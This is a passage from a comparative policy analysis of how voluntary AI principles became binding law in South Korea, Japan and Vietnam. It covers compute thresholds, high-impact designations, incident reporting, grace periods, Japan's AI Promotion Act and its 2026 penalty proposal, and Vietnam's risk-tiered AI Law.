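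The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) justified the 10²⁶ figure by citing overseas rules, including California's, and advances in the technology. Park objects that training computation is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do, because models now gain much of their ability from computation they use while answering.

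### What a high-performance developer would have to do

A developer that meets the test must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results of both to the minister. According to Eichen, the detailed rules require quarterly updates to the record of risks and red-team testing, in which people try to make a system fail or misbehave. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams must assess the risks.

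The developer has three months to submit its documents after determining that a system qualifies, and one month after a change that increases the risk. It must report a safety incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning about it, then send an initial response report within seven days and a resolution report within 15. The final rules appear stricter on incident reporting than the September 2025 draft, which, as Baker Botts described it, allowed seven days to report a serious incident.

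In some ways Article 32 goes beyond the Seoul commitments, which had no deadline for reporting incidents to a government. It is weaker in other ways. The companies had promised to name an intolerable level of risk and not to deploy a model that exceeded it. The article requires them to reduce risks but sets no level of risk at which they must stop. The companies had also promised to publish their frameworks, while the article requires them to send the results to the minister.

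Naver and Samsung had both signed the commitments, but no Korean model was large enough for Article 32 to apply, so their promises about frontier models remained voluntary.

### High-impact AI and the way out of it

The ten fields in which AI can be high-impact also include energy, drinking water, transport and school assessment. The decree could have added more fields but did not. A system in one of these fields is high-impact only if its possible effects are serious enough.

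Companies decide for themselves whether a system is high-impact. If they are unsure, they can ask the ministry, which generally answers within 30 days but can take another 30. The guidelines give different criteria for each field, but human involvement matters in many of them. According to Eichen, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision. It is more likely to be high-impact if the person merely approves whatever the system recommends.

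In January 2026, the government told reporters that no domestic service was high-impact. It expected the category to apply in future to cars that can drive without human help in at least some conditions.

Oddly, this means the human oversight duty in Article 34 applies mainly to systems that operate with little human involvement in the first place. Suppose a bank uses AI to recommend which loans to approve, but a loan officer makes the decision. The bank's system probably falls outside the category, so the article doesn't require the bank or its supplier to provide human oversight or do anything else.

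There is a reasonable case for exempting a company that provides meaningful human review. If that review is the protection the law is meant to ensure, the other protections may be less necessary. But the company also escapes the duties to manage risk, explain results and keep records for the ministry, and an overworked loan officer can gradually start approving everything. Under the guidelines, a reviewer who is only there for show doesn't count, but someone still has to check that the review is real, and the company classifies its own system.

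For a system that qualifies, Article 34 requires a risk management plan, an explanation plan, a user protection plan, human oversight and documents recording all of these. The supplier has to keep the documents for five years and post their main points, except trade secrets, on its website, along with the name and contact details of whoever oversees the system. The guidelines add most of the measures that would change the product itself, such as tests on varied scenarios, defences against attack and an emergency stop.

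The decree also reduces duplication. If a developer has taken the required measures on risk, explanation and user protection, a company that uses its AI without significantly changing it counts as having taken them too. This doesn't extend to human oversight or documentation. Some suppliers of medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and autonomous ships are exempt from all or part of Article 34 if they follow the laws for their own industry. The exemptions need not make these products less safe, because a nuclear regulator, for example, probably knows more about reactor safety than the ICT ministry does.

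### Impact assessment

Article 35 asks companies to endeavour to make a rights assessment. The decree lists what the assessment must include, such as the groups affected, the rights at stake, how people will use the product, and plans to prevent harm and compensate for it. In the hiring example, this is the first provision that addresses the job applicant.

The assessment duty is the only one of the act's regulatory duties that protects affected people rather than users, and it is also the weakest. The ministry can neither order a company to do an assessment nor fine it for not doing one. The only incentives are the preference in public procurement and the money the ministry planned to provide towards the cost.

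The duty also falls on companies that may know little about those people. A reseller of hiring software, for example, never meets the applicants and may not know how its customer will use the scores. Park expects such companies to carry out "imaginary assessments" based on possible uses. The hiring company could do a much better assessment, but as a user it has no duty to do one.

### Domestic representatives

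Article 36 helps the ministry reach companies abroad. A foreign company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint a representative there if it meets any one of four conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year
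- an earlier fine under the act for ignoring an order

The November 2025 draft had a wider fourth condition, which applied when the ministry had asked a company for information about an incident. Under the final version, a smaller foreign company that has a serious accident doesn't need a representative unless the ministry has fined it.

The representative submits safety results under Article 32 and helps the company carry out its duties for high-impact AI. South Korea's experience with foreign games companies showed that appointing a representative is a formality, but without one the ministry may struggle to find anyone to serve with an order.

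### Which breaches lead to a fine

Jie reported that the ministry could fine a company only if it ignored a corrective order. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) shows that this is true of only some duties.

| Duty | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|
| Advance notice that a product uses AI | Fine |
| Labels on AI output | Corrective order, then a fine if the company ignores it |
| High-performance AI duties | Corrective order, then a fine if the company ignores it |
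| High-impact AI duties | Corrective order, then a fine if the company ignores it |
| Impact assessment | Nothing |
| Domestic representative | Fine |

The two duties that can lead directly to a fine are the easiest to meet on paper. One takes a sentence in the terms of use, and the other takes a letter of appointment. A company that fails to manage the risks of a high-impact system first gets an order and a chance to fix the problem. This makes some sense, because an official can easily see whether a notice exists, while judging a risk plan takes discussion, but it means companies can be fined most quickly for breaching the duties that do least for safety.

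### What the grace period suspends

Accounts differ on what the grace period covers. Cooley and Eichen mention only fines, whereas Park and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, also include investigations.

The ministry's position changed. In November 2025 it promised at least a year without fines and said it was still gathering opinions on how to run the scheme. In January 2026 it extended the grace period to investigations, except in serious cases, in announcements that Park and Shin & Kim both cite. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, held a briefing two days before the act took effect, and Jie, reporting on it, also wrote that the ministry would suspend both fines and investigations. So the accounts that say the grace period covers investigations are right. The ministry may extend the period beyond a year.

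It is less clear whether the ministry can still issue corrective orders. Eichen writes that it can, while Shin & Kim count them among the things it has suspended. The power to issue orders is in Article 40, which the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) titles "Fact-finding investigations". The ministry still has this power in law, but if it isn't investigating, it will seldom have the facts it needs to use it.

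The duties have applied since 22 January 2026. A company that ignores them during the grace period is breaking the law, and a customer could cite this in a contract dispute. But suspending investigations weakens enforcement more than suspending only fines would have, because an agency that investigates without punishing still learns how companies behave and can warn them. In terms of Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, the ministry gave up most of the middle for a year, and kept persuasion at the bottom and a response to disasters near the top.

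### The eight provisions compared with their source texts

| Provision | In the voluntary texts | In the rules of 22 January 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and mitigation | 2020: strive to prevent risks. Seoul: assess, set limits, stop if necessary | Required for high-impact and high-performance AI | Kept as a duty for both groups; the promise to stop dropped |
| Testing before release | Seoul: evaluate models before release | Not named in the articles on either group; detailed rules and guidelines call for it | Mostly moved to guidelines |
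| Human oversight | 2020: strive to let users control a system | Required for high-impact AI | Kept as a duty, for few systems |
| Labelling and disclosure | 2020: tell users about AI and its risks | Notice and labels required for generative AI; notice for high-impact AI | Kept as a duty; labels added, warning of risks dropped |
| Incident reporting | No duty to report to an authority | Reports to the ministry for high-performance AI | Newly added, for very few systems |
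| Outside evaluation | Seoul: consider it as appropriate | State support for voluntary certification; suppliers of high-impact AI are to endeavour to obtain it | Kept as a duty to endeavour |
| Record-keeping | None | Five years for high-impact AI | Newly added |
| Redress | 2020: make clear who is responsible | Guidelines ask for efforts to compensate users | Moved to guidelines, for users only |

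Labelling and disclosure is the only provision that became binding for a large number of products already on the market. Two theories correctly predicted that labelling would become binding early, one because labels are familiar and the other because they are cheap.

Incident reporting was supposed to show which of those theories was right, but the result is ambiguous. It became binding immediately, as we would expect of a practice familiar from other industries. But it applies only to high-performance AI, and the reports go to the ministry rather than the public, so companies had little reason to fight it. Under the guidelines, suppliers of high-impact medical or hiring software should have procedures for incidents, but the AI Basic Act doesn't require them to report incidents to the ministry.

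Outside evaluation stayed voluntary, as the pre-emption theory predicts, and there is some evidence that companies pressed for this. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, warned the government in 2021 to be careful about turning ethical principles into legal rules. In October 2025, as Park records, it asked the ministry not to make external certification or verification compulsory, and the ministry didn't make either compulsory. That doesn't prove the request worked, because the statute had already made certification voluntary.

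Companies could meet many of these requirements with paperwork alone. A company can give advance notice, keep documents, name an overseer and appoint a domestic representative without changing its AI system. A risk management plan might lead to changes, but a company can also write one after finishing the product. Labels change the output, but not what the system can do. The rules that would affect a system's design most, such as those on testing and emergency stops, are either in guidelines or apply only to high-performance AI.

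### Did the decree empty the act?

Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, argued in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the ministry had used the September 2025 draft decree to delay the act's consequences and shrink its reach. The ministry promised a period without fines, which it compared to a regulatory moratorium in its own documents. It also set the computation threshold ten times higher than the EU's, added no new high-impact fields, and let companies rely on what their developers had done. Min expects meaningful oversight to come from South Korea's data protection law instead.

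The ministry narrowed the act a great deal, but some of these weaknesses were there from the start. The Assembly set the maximum fine at 30 million won, attached no sanction to the impact assessment and wrote "users" instead of "affected people". The ministry couldn't have corrected any of this by decree. It chose, however, to add two conditions to the high-performance test, to let companies give notice in their terms of use, and to suspend investigations. The guidelines, rather than the decree, took most systems with real human review out of the high-impact category and treated companies like the one in the hiring example as users.

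Other critics object to the paperwork. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from an American think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, praises the act's support for industry but calls its regulatory mandates blunt. The Korean edition argues that computation thresholds, labels and high-impact designations add administrative work without making companies more accountable. Lee wants higher penalties but similarly objects that the act's assessments and reports focus on process and do little to ensure that the resulting systems are safe.

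The ministry argues that South Korea needed a law it could start with. Deputy minister Kim told reporters that the act passed not because it was perfect but "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going." In November 2025 the ministry said it had put promotion before regulation and kept requirements to the necessary minimum, given international trends and the state of the domestic industry. Canada's AI bill had already lapsed, and that same month the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's high-risk rules. In South Korea, 98 per cent of the 101 AI startups in a December 2025 survey that Lee cites said they did not feel prepared to comply.

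This is a good argument for going easy on startups and for not regulating medical devices twice, but it is much less persuasive for high-performance AI. Any company that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations can also afford to write a risk report, and several of these companies had promised to do most of what Article 32 requires. Applying the article to every system above the threshold would have burdened a few very large companies but no Korean startups.

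South Korea's presidential council on AI strategy wrote in its action plan that the act's regulatory provisions lacked clarity, fairness, enforceability and consistency with international practice. (Park, who belongs to one of the council's divisions, had campaigned for changes along these lines.) The council considered postponing the act but settled for amending it after it took effect. It wants lighter record-keeping and fewer duties for companies that provide other firms' AI, which would weaken the act further. But it also wants the act to protect affected people instead of users, which would give the job applicant a right to the notice and protection that currently go to the employer.

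## Japan: from business guidelines to the AI Promotion Act

Japan's government spent nine years writing and revising voluntary AI principles before parliament, the Diet, passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act has no penalties and leaves almost every safety rule in guidelines. Eighteen months later, the government was drafting a bill that would bind providers of the most advanced systems.

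### How the guidelines merged

In 2016 Japan hosted the G7, the group of large rich democracies, and Sanae Takaichi, then minister of internal affairs and now prime minister, proposed eight principles for AI research. Kyoko Yoshinaga, a legal scholar at Keio University, traces what followed in *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025):

- In 2017 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published guidelines for AI developers.
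- In 2019 a Cabinet Office council issued the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, seven broad principles that included privacy, security and fairness.
- The same year, the internal affairs ministry published ten principles for organisations that use AI.
- In 2022 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry released guidelines on putting the principles into practice, with case studies on managing risk.

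In April 2024, the two ministries merged their three sets of guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business, which build on the Social Principles. The new guidelines apply to companies that develop, provide or use AI. Their ten principles are human-centred AI, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education, fair competition and innovation.

The 2016 list included controllability as a safety principle, and under the 2017 guidelines developers "should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems". It was no longer a separate principle among the ten of 2024, and Yoshinaga suggests reviving it as AI becomes more autonomous. So a provision can weaken when one voluntary text replaces another, before any legislature acts on it.

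The ministries revise the guidelines often. According to Timewell, a Japanese technology company, the version of 31 March 2026 is the first to cover AI agents and AI in physical machines. An expert group has been reviewing the section on risks since August 2026, but the officials' papers for its first three meetings are not public, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (*AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開*, 2026).

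### The Hiroshima Process

Japan hosted the G7 again in 2023 and began the Hiroshima AI Process. That December, the process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Under the code, these organisations should assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, test it before release with both internal and independent testers, share information about incidents, and label AI-generated content where technically feasible. By October 2025, 58 countries and regions had joined a group supporting the process, but joining doesn't bind a country's companies to the code.

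The G7 then worked on a reporting framework in 2024, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened it in February 2025. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but participation is voluntary, and companies write their own reports.

The link between the Hiroshima texts and the act is unusually well documented. Article 13 tells the government to write guidelines that follow "international norms". When the Cabinet Office explained the bill in January 2025 to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks draft laws, its explanatory notes (2025) gave the Hiroshima principles as an existing example of these norms. No comparable record connects South Korea's human oversight duty to its 2020 standards. But Article 13 only tells the government to write more guidelines,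 and the act does not turn any of the Hiroshima requests into a duty on developers.

### Why the government wanted a statute

Binding rules for advanced models were under discussion well before the bill. In February 2024, lawyers and an academic in a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party asked in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024) whether advanced models needed binding rules. That May, the government paper *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024) considered developers of high-impact, high-risk AI separately from other companies.

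A government study group then met seven times from July 2024. Its interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), recommended legislation and described three problems that guidelines alone had not solved.

The government didn't know enough about what companies were doing. It needed information about their systems to help them make AI safe and to decide whether new rules were needed. The group therefore thought a law should let the government ask domestic and foreign companies for information and other cooperation.

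Foreign companies also supplied much of the generative AI used in Japan. Exempting them from any new duties would have put domestic companies at a disadvantage. The group suggested considering rules that expressly covered foreign providers, and dealing with them through a Japanese branch or representative if they had one.

The last problem was public distrust. The accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. Only 13 per cent of Japanese respondents thought existing rules and laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share of the 17. The share who thought AI needed regulation, 77 per cent, was about average.

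Officials treated this distrust largely as an obstacle to using AI. The Cabinet Office's notes cite a 2024 poll in which about 80 per cent of people who had used AI felt more hope than anxiety about its spread, while about 70 per cent of those who had not used it felt more anxiety than hope. The Cabinet Office argues that people would use AI more if the government dealt with their fears. Its notes also state that the drafters referred throughout to a 2014 statute promoting health and medical research. Given that model, it is unsurprising that the act contains so few rules for companies.

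The study group considered stronger rules and accepted that penalties make a law more effective. But it thought Japanese companies were generally careful to obey the law, and worried that they would hold back new products for fear of breaking it. It recommended legal restrictions only where voluntary efforts couldn't be expected to work, and argued that a statute could influence companies in Japan and abroad simply by stating their duties.

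That argument is more convincing for Japanese companies than for foreign ones. If domestic companies take statutes so seriously, a duty without a penalty may be enough for them. A company based abroad may have less to lose by ignoring a request from the Japanese government, and foreign companies were one of the group's main reasons for wanting a law.

The group also checked which existing laws applied to AI risks. For example, defamation and fraud law covered deepfakes, and product liability law covered faulty machines. The only risk in its table with no applicable law was humans losing control of a future AI with general abilities, and the act did not specifically address it.

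The public could comment on the draft report for about four weeks. The study group's secretariat (2025) counted 4,557 comments, 93 per cent of them from individuals.

### Which verbs bind companies

The act took full effect on 1 September 2025. In the official translation, the duties differ by who holds them:

| Who | Verb | What they are to do |
|---|---|---|
| Research institutions (Art. 6) | "are to endeavor" | Research AI, train people, and cooperate with government measures |
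| Businesses that develop, provide or use AI (Art. 7) | "is to endeavor" | Become more efficient and create new industries |
| The same businesses (Art. 7) | "must cooperate" | Support measures by the national and local governments |
| Citizens (Art. 8) | "are to endeavor" | Understand AI better and cooperate with government measures |
| The national government (Arts. 13 and 16) | "is to" | Write guidelines, collect information, analyse harm to people's rights, and give guidance and advice |

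Businesses are the only group outside government with a duty to cooperate, rather than a duty to try to cooperate. FPF's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by a data protection think tank, wrongly describes this as a duty to "endeavor to cooperate". The Cabinet Office's notes call it a duty to cooperate and show that the drafters chose the wording deliberately, because businesses connect research with society.

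The duty is strongly worded but very vague, because Article 7 refers to "measures" without naming any. A narrow reading, that a company should answer reasonable inquiries and not obstruct policy, fits the rest of the act better than a broad one, which might oblige a company to follow every AI guideline the government issues. Those guidelines are voluntary by their own terms, and under Japan's general law on administrative guidance a company may refuse an official's request. On either reading, no agency can order a company to comply or fine it for refusing.

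Article 16 is similarly limited. It requires the government to study AI trends, analyse cases in which improper use has harmed people's rights, and respond with guidance, advice, information or "other necessary measures". It does not empower the government to enter offices, demand documents or test models. A company that receives a question has only a general duty to cooperate under Article 7.

The act comes closest to a safety rule in Article 3(4), which states that improper development or use of AI could assist crime, leak personal information or infringe copyright, and calls for transparency "and other necessary measures". The Cabinet Office's notes give watermarks on AI output as an example. But the paragraph is a basic principle for public policy and doesn't specify which companies must be transparent, about what or to whom.

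The definition in Article 7 covers foreign companies because it applies to "any person" who intends to offer AI products or use AI in business. The act doesn't mention them separately or require them to have a local representative, whereas South Korea's act requires one for large foreign companies. The legislature did less here than the study group had suggested.

### The power to publish a company's name

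Several accounts say the government can publish the names of companies that misbehave. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, says this is part of the government's authority under Article 16. FPF is more cautious, citing Japanese news reports that the government would probably have this authority.

The article does not mention publishing names. The official English outline of the act lists "announcement" alongside guidance and advice, but this looks like a loose translation, because the matching line in the Cabinet Office's Japanese slides (2025) uses the ordinary term for providing information. If a power to publish names exists, it must come from the government's task of providing information or from "other necessary measures".

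A minister's answer in the Diet could show how the government meant to interpret those words, but it couldn't create a power that they don't contain. The supplementary resolutions that the Cabinet Office lists for both houses couldn't create one either, because they express what legislators want from the government but aren't part of the statute.

Other Japanese legislation grants this power explicitly. For example, since its 1997 revision, the Equal Employment Opportunity Act has allowed the minister to publicise an employer's failure to follow a recommendation to correct certain breaches. The AI Promotion Act has no such clause, so the reason for publishing matters a great deal. Warning people that an AI service is leaking their data would be a natural use of Article 16. Naming a company to punish it for ignoring advice would be much harder to defend, because the Administrative Procedure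 Act forbids officials to disadvantage anyone for refusing guidance.

The threat may still work, since a company that fears for its reputation might comply before a court decides whether the threat is lawful.

### What the act left to the plan and guidelines

The act created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every other minister joins. It can ask ministries and local governments for documents and explanations, and may ask others for cooperation when it finds it "particularly necessary". A team of experts and a council of around forty officials work under the headquarters, according to *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

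The headquarters drafts the AI basic plan, which the Cabinet must approve. According to Timewell, the first plan, of 23 December 2025, includes more than ¥1 trillion of investment in AI and a government AI system for 100,000 public servants. It also aims to expand the Japan AI Safety Institute, a public body that evaluates AI models, towards 200 staff. A bigger institute could improve safety testing even if no company had to submit to it. The plan directs the government's own work and spending, and creates no duties for companies.

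On 19 December 2025, the government issued the guidelines that Article 13 requires. They are often called the appropriateness guidelines because their full title refers to ensuring the appropriateness of AI research, development and use. The study group had proposed that the guidelines cover ways to reduce improper outputs, information about a system's risks, and suitable transparency about training data. Article 13 lists none of these subjects, and the government can rewrite the guidelines without the Diet's approval.

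They didn't replace the earlier texts. The AI Guidelines for Business remain in force alongside them, and the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) still lists the 2019 Social Principles among the country's main AI strategies. A company now has at least two sets of general, non-binding government guidelines to follow.

The government can revise soft law more quickly than a statute, partly because fewer people get a chance to object. In June 2026, six months after the first plan, it released a draft revision with more emphasis on cyberattacks using advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, complained that the comment period lasted less than a week and that the government had handled the appropriateness guidelines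 in much the same way.

### The 2026 proposal for advanced AI

A Cabinet Office working group began reviewing the act on 28 October 2026. By 18 November it had a written outline of binding rules, which 日本時事新聞 described in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). They would apply to providers of AI capable enough to play a central part in serious harm, such as a cyberattack, a terrorist attack with biological or nuclear material, or major disruption caused by the AI's own unexpected behaviour. The outline has five parts:

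- a duty to take measures to keep AI safe
- a duty to report serious harm, and a power for the government to demand reports
- government powers to recommend safety measures and then order them
- penalties for breaking a reporting duty or an order
- a larger role for the AI Safety Institute

The group calls the penalties "indirect". A company wouldn't be punished for neglecting safety alone, but only if the government intervened and the company defied it. South Korea's corrective orders work similarly. The outline is not entirely consistent about when defiance becomes punishable, since one passage refers to ignoring a recommendation and another to violating an order. The difference matters because a company can't freely refuse a recommendation backed by a penalty.

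The reasons for the change match the problems the study group had described in 2025. The working group wrote that some companies had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16. It also cited binding laws in California and the EU and growing fears of AI misuse. This time it expressly covered foreign providers if people in Japan used their services to a certain extent.

Six companies spoke to the group on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts by developers insufficient and supported binding rules limited to the most advanced models, including incident reports and risk reports every six months. It also wanted reports to the Hiroshima framework to count towards any legal duty. Google asked the government to avoid duties that would apply before release and to limit incident reports mainly to cases that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions,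 a Japanese developer, wanted protection for trade secrets and equal treatment of foreign companies. (The government did not publish the submissions from OpenAI's Japanese arm and Sakana AI.)

A week later, the outline included protection for trade secrets, consistency with foreign rules and coverage of foreign providers. Companies may have influenced the outline, but officials had their own reasons to want all three. Anthropic may have had a competitive reason for its position, as DuPont did on ozone, or it may simply have thought the rules were necessary.

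On 27 November a government panel outlined the bill. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that it would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, and that the government wanted to finalise it early and then submit it to the Diet. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) lists proposed penalties of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) in fines and up to a year in prison, along with on-site inspections of companies whose safety measures are inadequate. The maximum fine would be about thirty times South Korea's.

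These figures are still proposals, and the working group's outline did not set the level of capability that would bring a model under the law or the safety measures its provider would have to take. Decisions on either could narrow the duty, as South Korea's decree did by adding conditions to the computation threshold.

### The eight provisions compared

| Provision | Voluntary texts of 2023–2024 | Act of 2025 | Outline of November 2026, for advanced AI only |
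|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life | No duty on companies | Duty to take safety measures |
| Testing before release | Test advanced systems before release | None | Not named |
| Human oversight | Consider having people judge outputs at suitable points | None | Not named |
| Labelling and disclosure | Tell people about AI use; mark AI content where feasible | Transparency as a principle for policy | Not named |
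| Incident reporting | Share information about incidents | Government analyses cases; companies must cooperate | Duty to report serious harm |
| Outside evaluation | Use independent testers for advanced systems | None | Larger role for the AI Safety Institute; no stated duty to submit models |
| Record-keeping | Document systems and decisions | None | Reports on demand, which would require some records |
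| Redress | Make clear who is responsible and respond to those affected | None; ordinary liability law applies | Not named |

All eight provisions stayed in guidelines under the 2025 act. The act does mention transparency, and its general duty to cooperate when the government asks applies to incident reporting. Neither change requires a company to disclose or report anything unless asked. A company can hardly use the act for box-ticking, because it sets no specific safety duty that a document could satisfy.

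Japan's provisions may become binding in a different order from South Korea's. Korean companies had to label AI output from the first day, while Japan's proposal begins with safety measures and incident reports for advanced AI and leaves labels voluntary. This fits poorly with the theory that companies accept low-cost duties first, and only partly with the theory that familiar duties become binding first, since incident reporting is familiar from other industries but labels are just as familiar. The government seems to have chosen provisions that address the fear of large-scale misuse of advanced models, which labels do little to prevent.

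### Two readings of the act

On a favourable reading, the act strengthens the guidelines by giving them a legal basis. The government must now have guidelines, and officials can cite a statute when they question a company about its conduct. Yoshinaga argues that Japanese companies already tend to follow guidelines, because a company that ignores them could damage its reputation, lose government support or prompt stricter rules. Companies also help to write the guidelines through expert commissions, which makes it harder for them to disown the result. If she is right, even a weak statute could raise standards.

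Yoshinaga supports this with an account of Japanese business culture, not compliance figures. The legal basis is also narrower than it looks. Article 13 supports the appropriateness guidelines, but the act never mentions the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries issued a year earlier.

Public procurement probably gives the business guidelines more force. In May 2025 the Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital services, issued a guideline on buying and using generative AI that applies the business guidelines' principles throughout procurement and contracts. The procurement guideline affects only companies that want government business, and it doesn't depend on the AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed the day after the guideline was issued.

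A more sceptical reading is that the act made voluntary rules permanent. Companies and officials could say Japan now had an AI law, which would weaken demand for a stricter one. The economy ministry had been more cautious in 2021, when it published a report favouring soft law "at least for the time being". The act also has a review clause that requires the government to consider changes and make any that prove necessary. The working group's review follows from that clause.

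The sceptical reading already looks wrong for advanced models. The weak act may have helped bring about the stronger proposal. The government used its power to ask questions, and when some companies didn't cooperate, the working group could cite this as a reason for penalties. This fits Braithwaite's view of persuasion without sanctions, though cyberattacks and foreign laws might have led Japan to the same proposal anyway.

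For other AI, the sceptical reading is much better supported. The working group wrote that regulating AI development and use as such would be inappropriate, that Japan's policy of promotion needn't change, and that existing laws and guidelines should continue to deal with most risks. It was also reluctant to put the same duties on companies that merely build an advanced model into their own services. A Japanese supplier of software that screens job applicants would therefore probably have no new duties, although South Korea's act can regulate such a supplier.

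## Vietnam: from nine principles to the Law on Artificial Intelligence

Vietnam's voluntary stage lasted eighteen months. On 11 June 2024, the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Decision 1290, which set out nine principles for responsible AI research and development. The National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025. The law puts many more duties on companies than Japan's, and it covers businesses that use other firms' AI, which South Korea's law mostly leaves out. But its heaviest duties apply only to 46 kinds of system on a government list, 31 of them in transport.

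### The two voluntary texts

The nine principles are cooperation and innovation, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, respect for human rights and dignity, support for users, and accountability. The ministry only encouraged developers to follow them. The list matches Japan's 2017 guidelines for AI developers almost item by item, in the same order, so Vietnam was already borrowing from abroad when it wrote its voluntary rules.

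Controllability is the most concrete of the nine principles. Under this principle, developers should assess a system's risks before it goes into practical use, for example by testing it in a laboratory. They should also consider how to monitor it and how to respond if it goes wrong, such as by shutting it down or disconnecting it from the network. The principles don't include reporting incidents to an authority, submitting to outside evaluation or compensating people for harm.

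Four months earlier, in February 2024, the digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had endorsed a regional guide on AI governance and ethics, which was also voluntary. It suggests that companies decide how closely people should supervise an AI system based on the likelihood and severity of harm from a wrong decision. A person might approve each decision, watch and take over when necessary, or not be involved at all.

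### Two statutes in 2025

In June 2025 the National Assembly passed the Digital Technology Industry Law, which had a chapter on AI. According to VietNamNet's *Vietnam mandates AI-generated content labels starting in 2026*, Article 44 required that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it was already obvious, and that certain AI-generated products carry identifiable marks from 1 January 2026.

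By early October 2025, before anyone had to comply with the AI chapter, drafts of a separate AI law to replace it were circulating. Versions 2.0 and 5.0 are dated only four days apart.

Article 33 of the Law on Artificial Intelligence, as translated in LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), annuls the whole of Chapter IV, the AI chapter, and four other provisions of the Digital Technology Industry Law. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026) correctly describes the earlier law's AI provisions as replaced. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam’s new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mistakenly describes them as continuing to apply alongside the new law. The rest of the earlier law remains in force, and AI companies can still claim incentives under it.

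| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2024 | Ministry issues the nine principles |
| June 2025 | Assembly passes the Digital Technology Industry Law |
| 10 December 2025 | Assembly passes the AI Law |
| 1 January 2026 | AI chapter of the earlier law takes effect |
| 1 March 2026 | AI Law takes effect and annuls that chapter |
| 1 May 2026 | Decree 142, with the detailed rules, takes effect |
| 15 August 2026 | List of high-risk systems takes effect |
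| 28 August 2026 | Ministry opens the portal for notices and reports |
| 1 March 2027 | Deadline for most existing systems |
| 1 September 2027 | Deadline for existing systems in health, education and finance |

The AI chapter was therefore in force for two months. This is hard to reconcile with the way-station account of soft law. Eighteen months is little time to learn from voluntary principles, and nobody could have learned from the chapter before it took effect.

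### Three levels of risk

The law distinguishes the developer who builds a system, the provider who puts it on the market, the deployer who uses it professionally, the user who interacts with it, and the affected person. Under this law, an employer who buys hiring software would be a deployer with duties of its own, and the job applicant would be an affected person. The Korean guidelines treat such an employer as only a user.

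How much this helps the applicant depends on the risk level. Providers classify their own systems before putting them into service.

| Level | Which systems | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Those that could significantly damage life, health, rights, or public or national interests | Classification dossier, notice to the ministry, conformity assessment | Risk management, logs, human oversight, periodic inspection |
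| Medium | Those that could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI | Classification dossier, notice to the ministry | Transparency, explanations to officials, sample testing |
| Low | All others | Nothing compulsory | Explanations to officials if there are signs of a violation |

The medium-risk level covers systems that could mislead people. A system that could do moderate harm without misleading anyone is low-risk unless it qualifies as high-risk. General chatbots are probably medium-risk, however capable they are, because the law has no separate category for the most advanced models, unlike the laws in South Korea and the EU.

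A conformity assessment is a check that a high-risk system meets the requirements of Article 14. The provider must manage risks and the quality of its data, keep technical documents and logs, and design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene. The deployer must use the system for its proper purpose and preserve people's ability to intervene. Both must give users and affected people general information about how the system works, but needn't disclose trade secrets.

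Some duties apply more widely. Providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated sound, images and video. Deployers must visibly label realistic imitations of real people or events and tell the public about other AI content that could confuse people about what is real.

Everyone in the chain also has duties after a serious incident, which the law defines as an event that causes or is likely to cause significant damage. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. South Korea's AI act requires incident reports only from developers of high-performance AI.

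### Prohibited acts, compensation and fines

Article 7 bans some uses of AI, including the systematic use of fake people or events to deceive and seriously harm people, and the exploitation of vulnerable groups. It also bans anyone from disabling the human control mechanisms or removing the labels that the law requires. An employee who switches off an emergency stop to save time could therefore break the law even if the supplier had fully complied with it.

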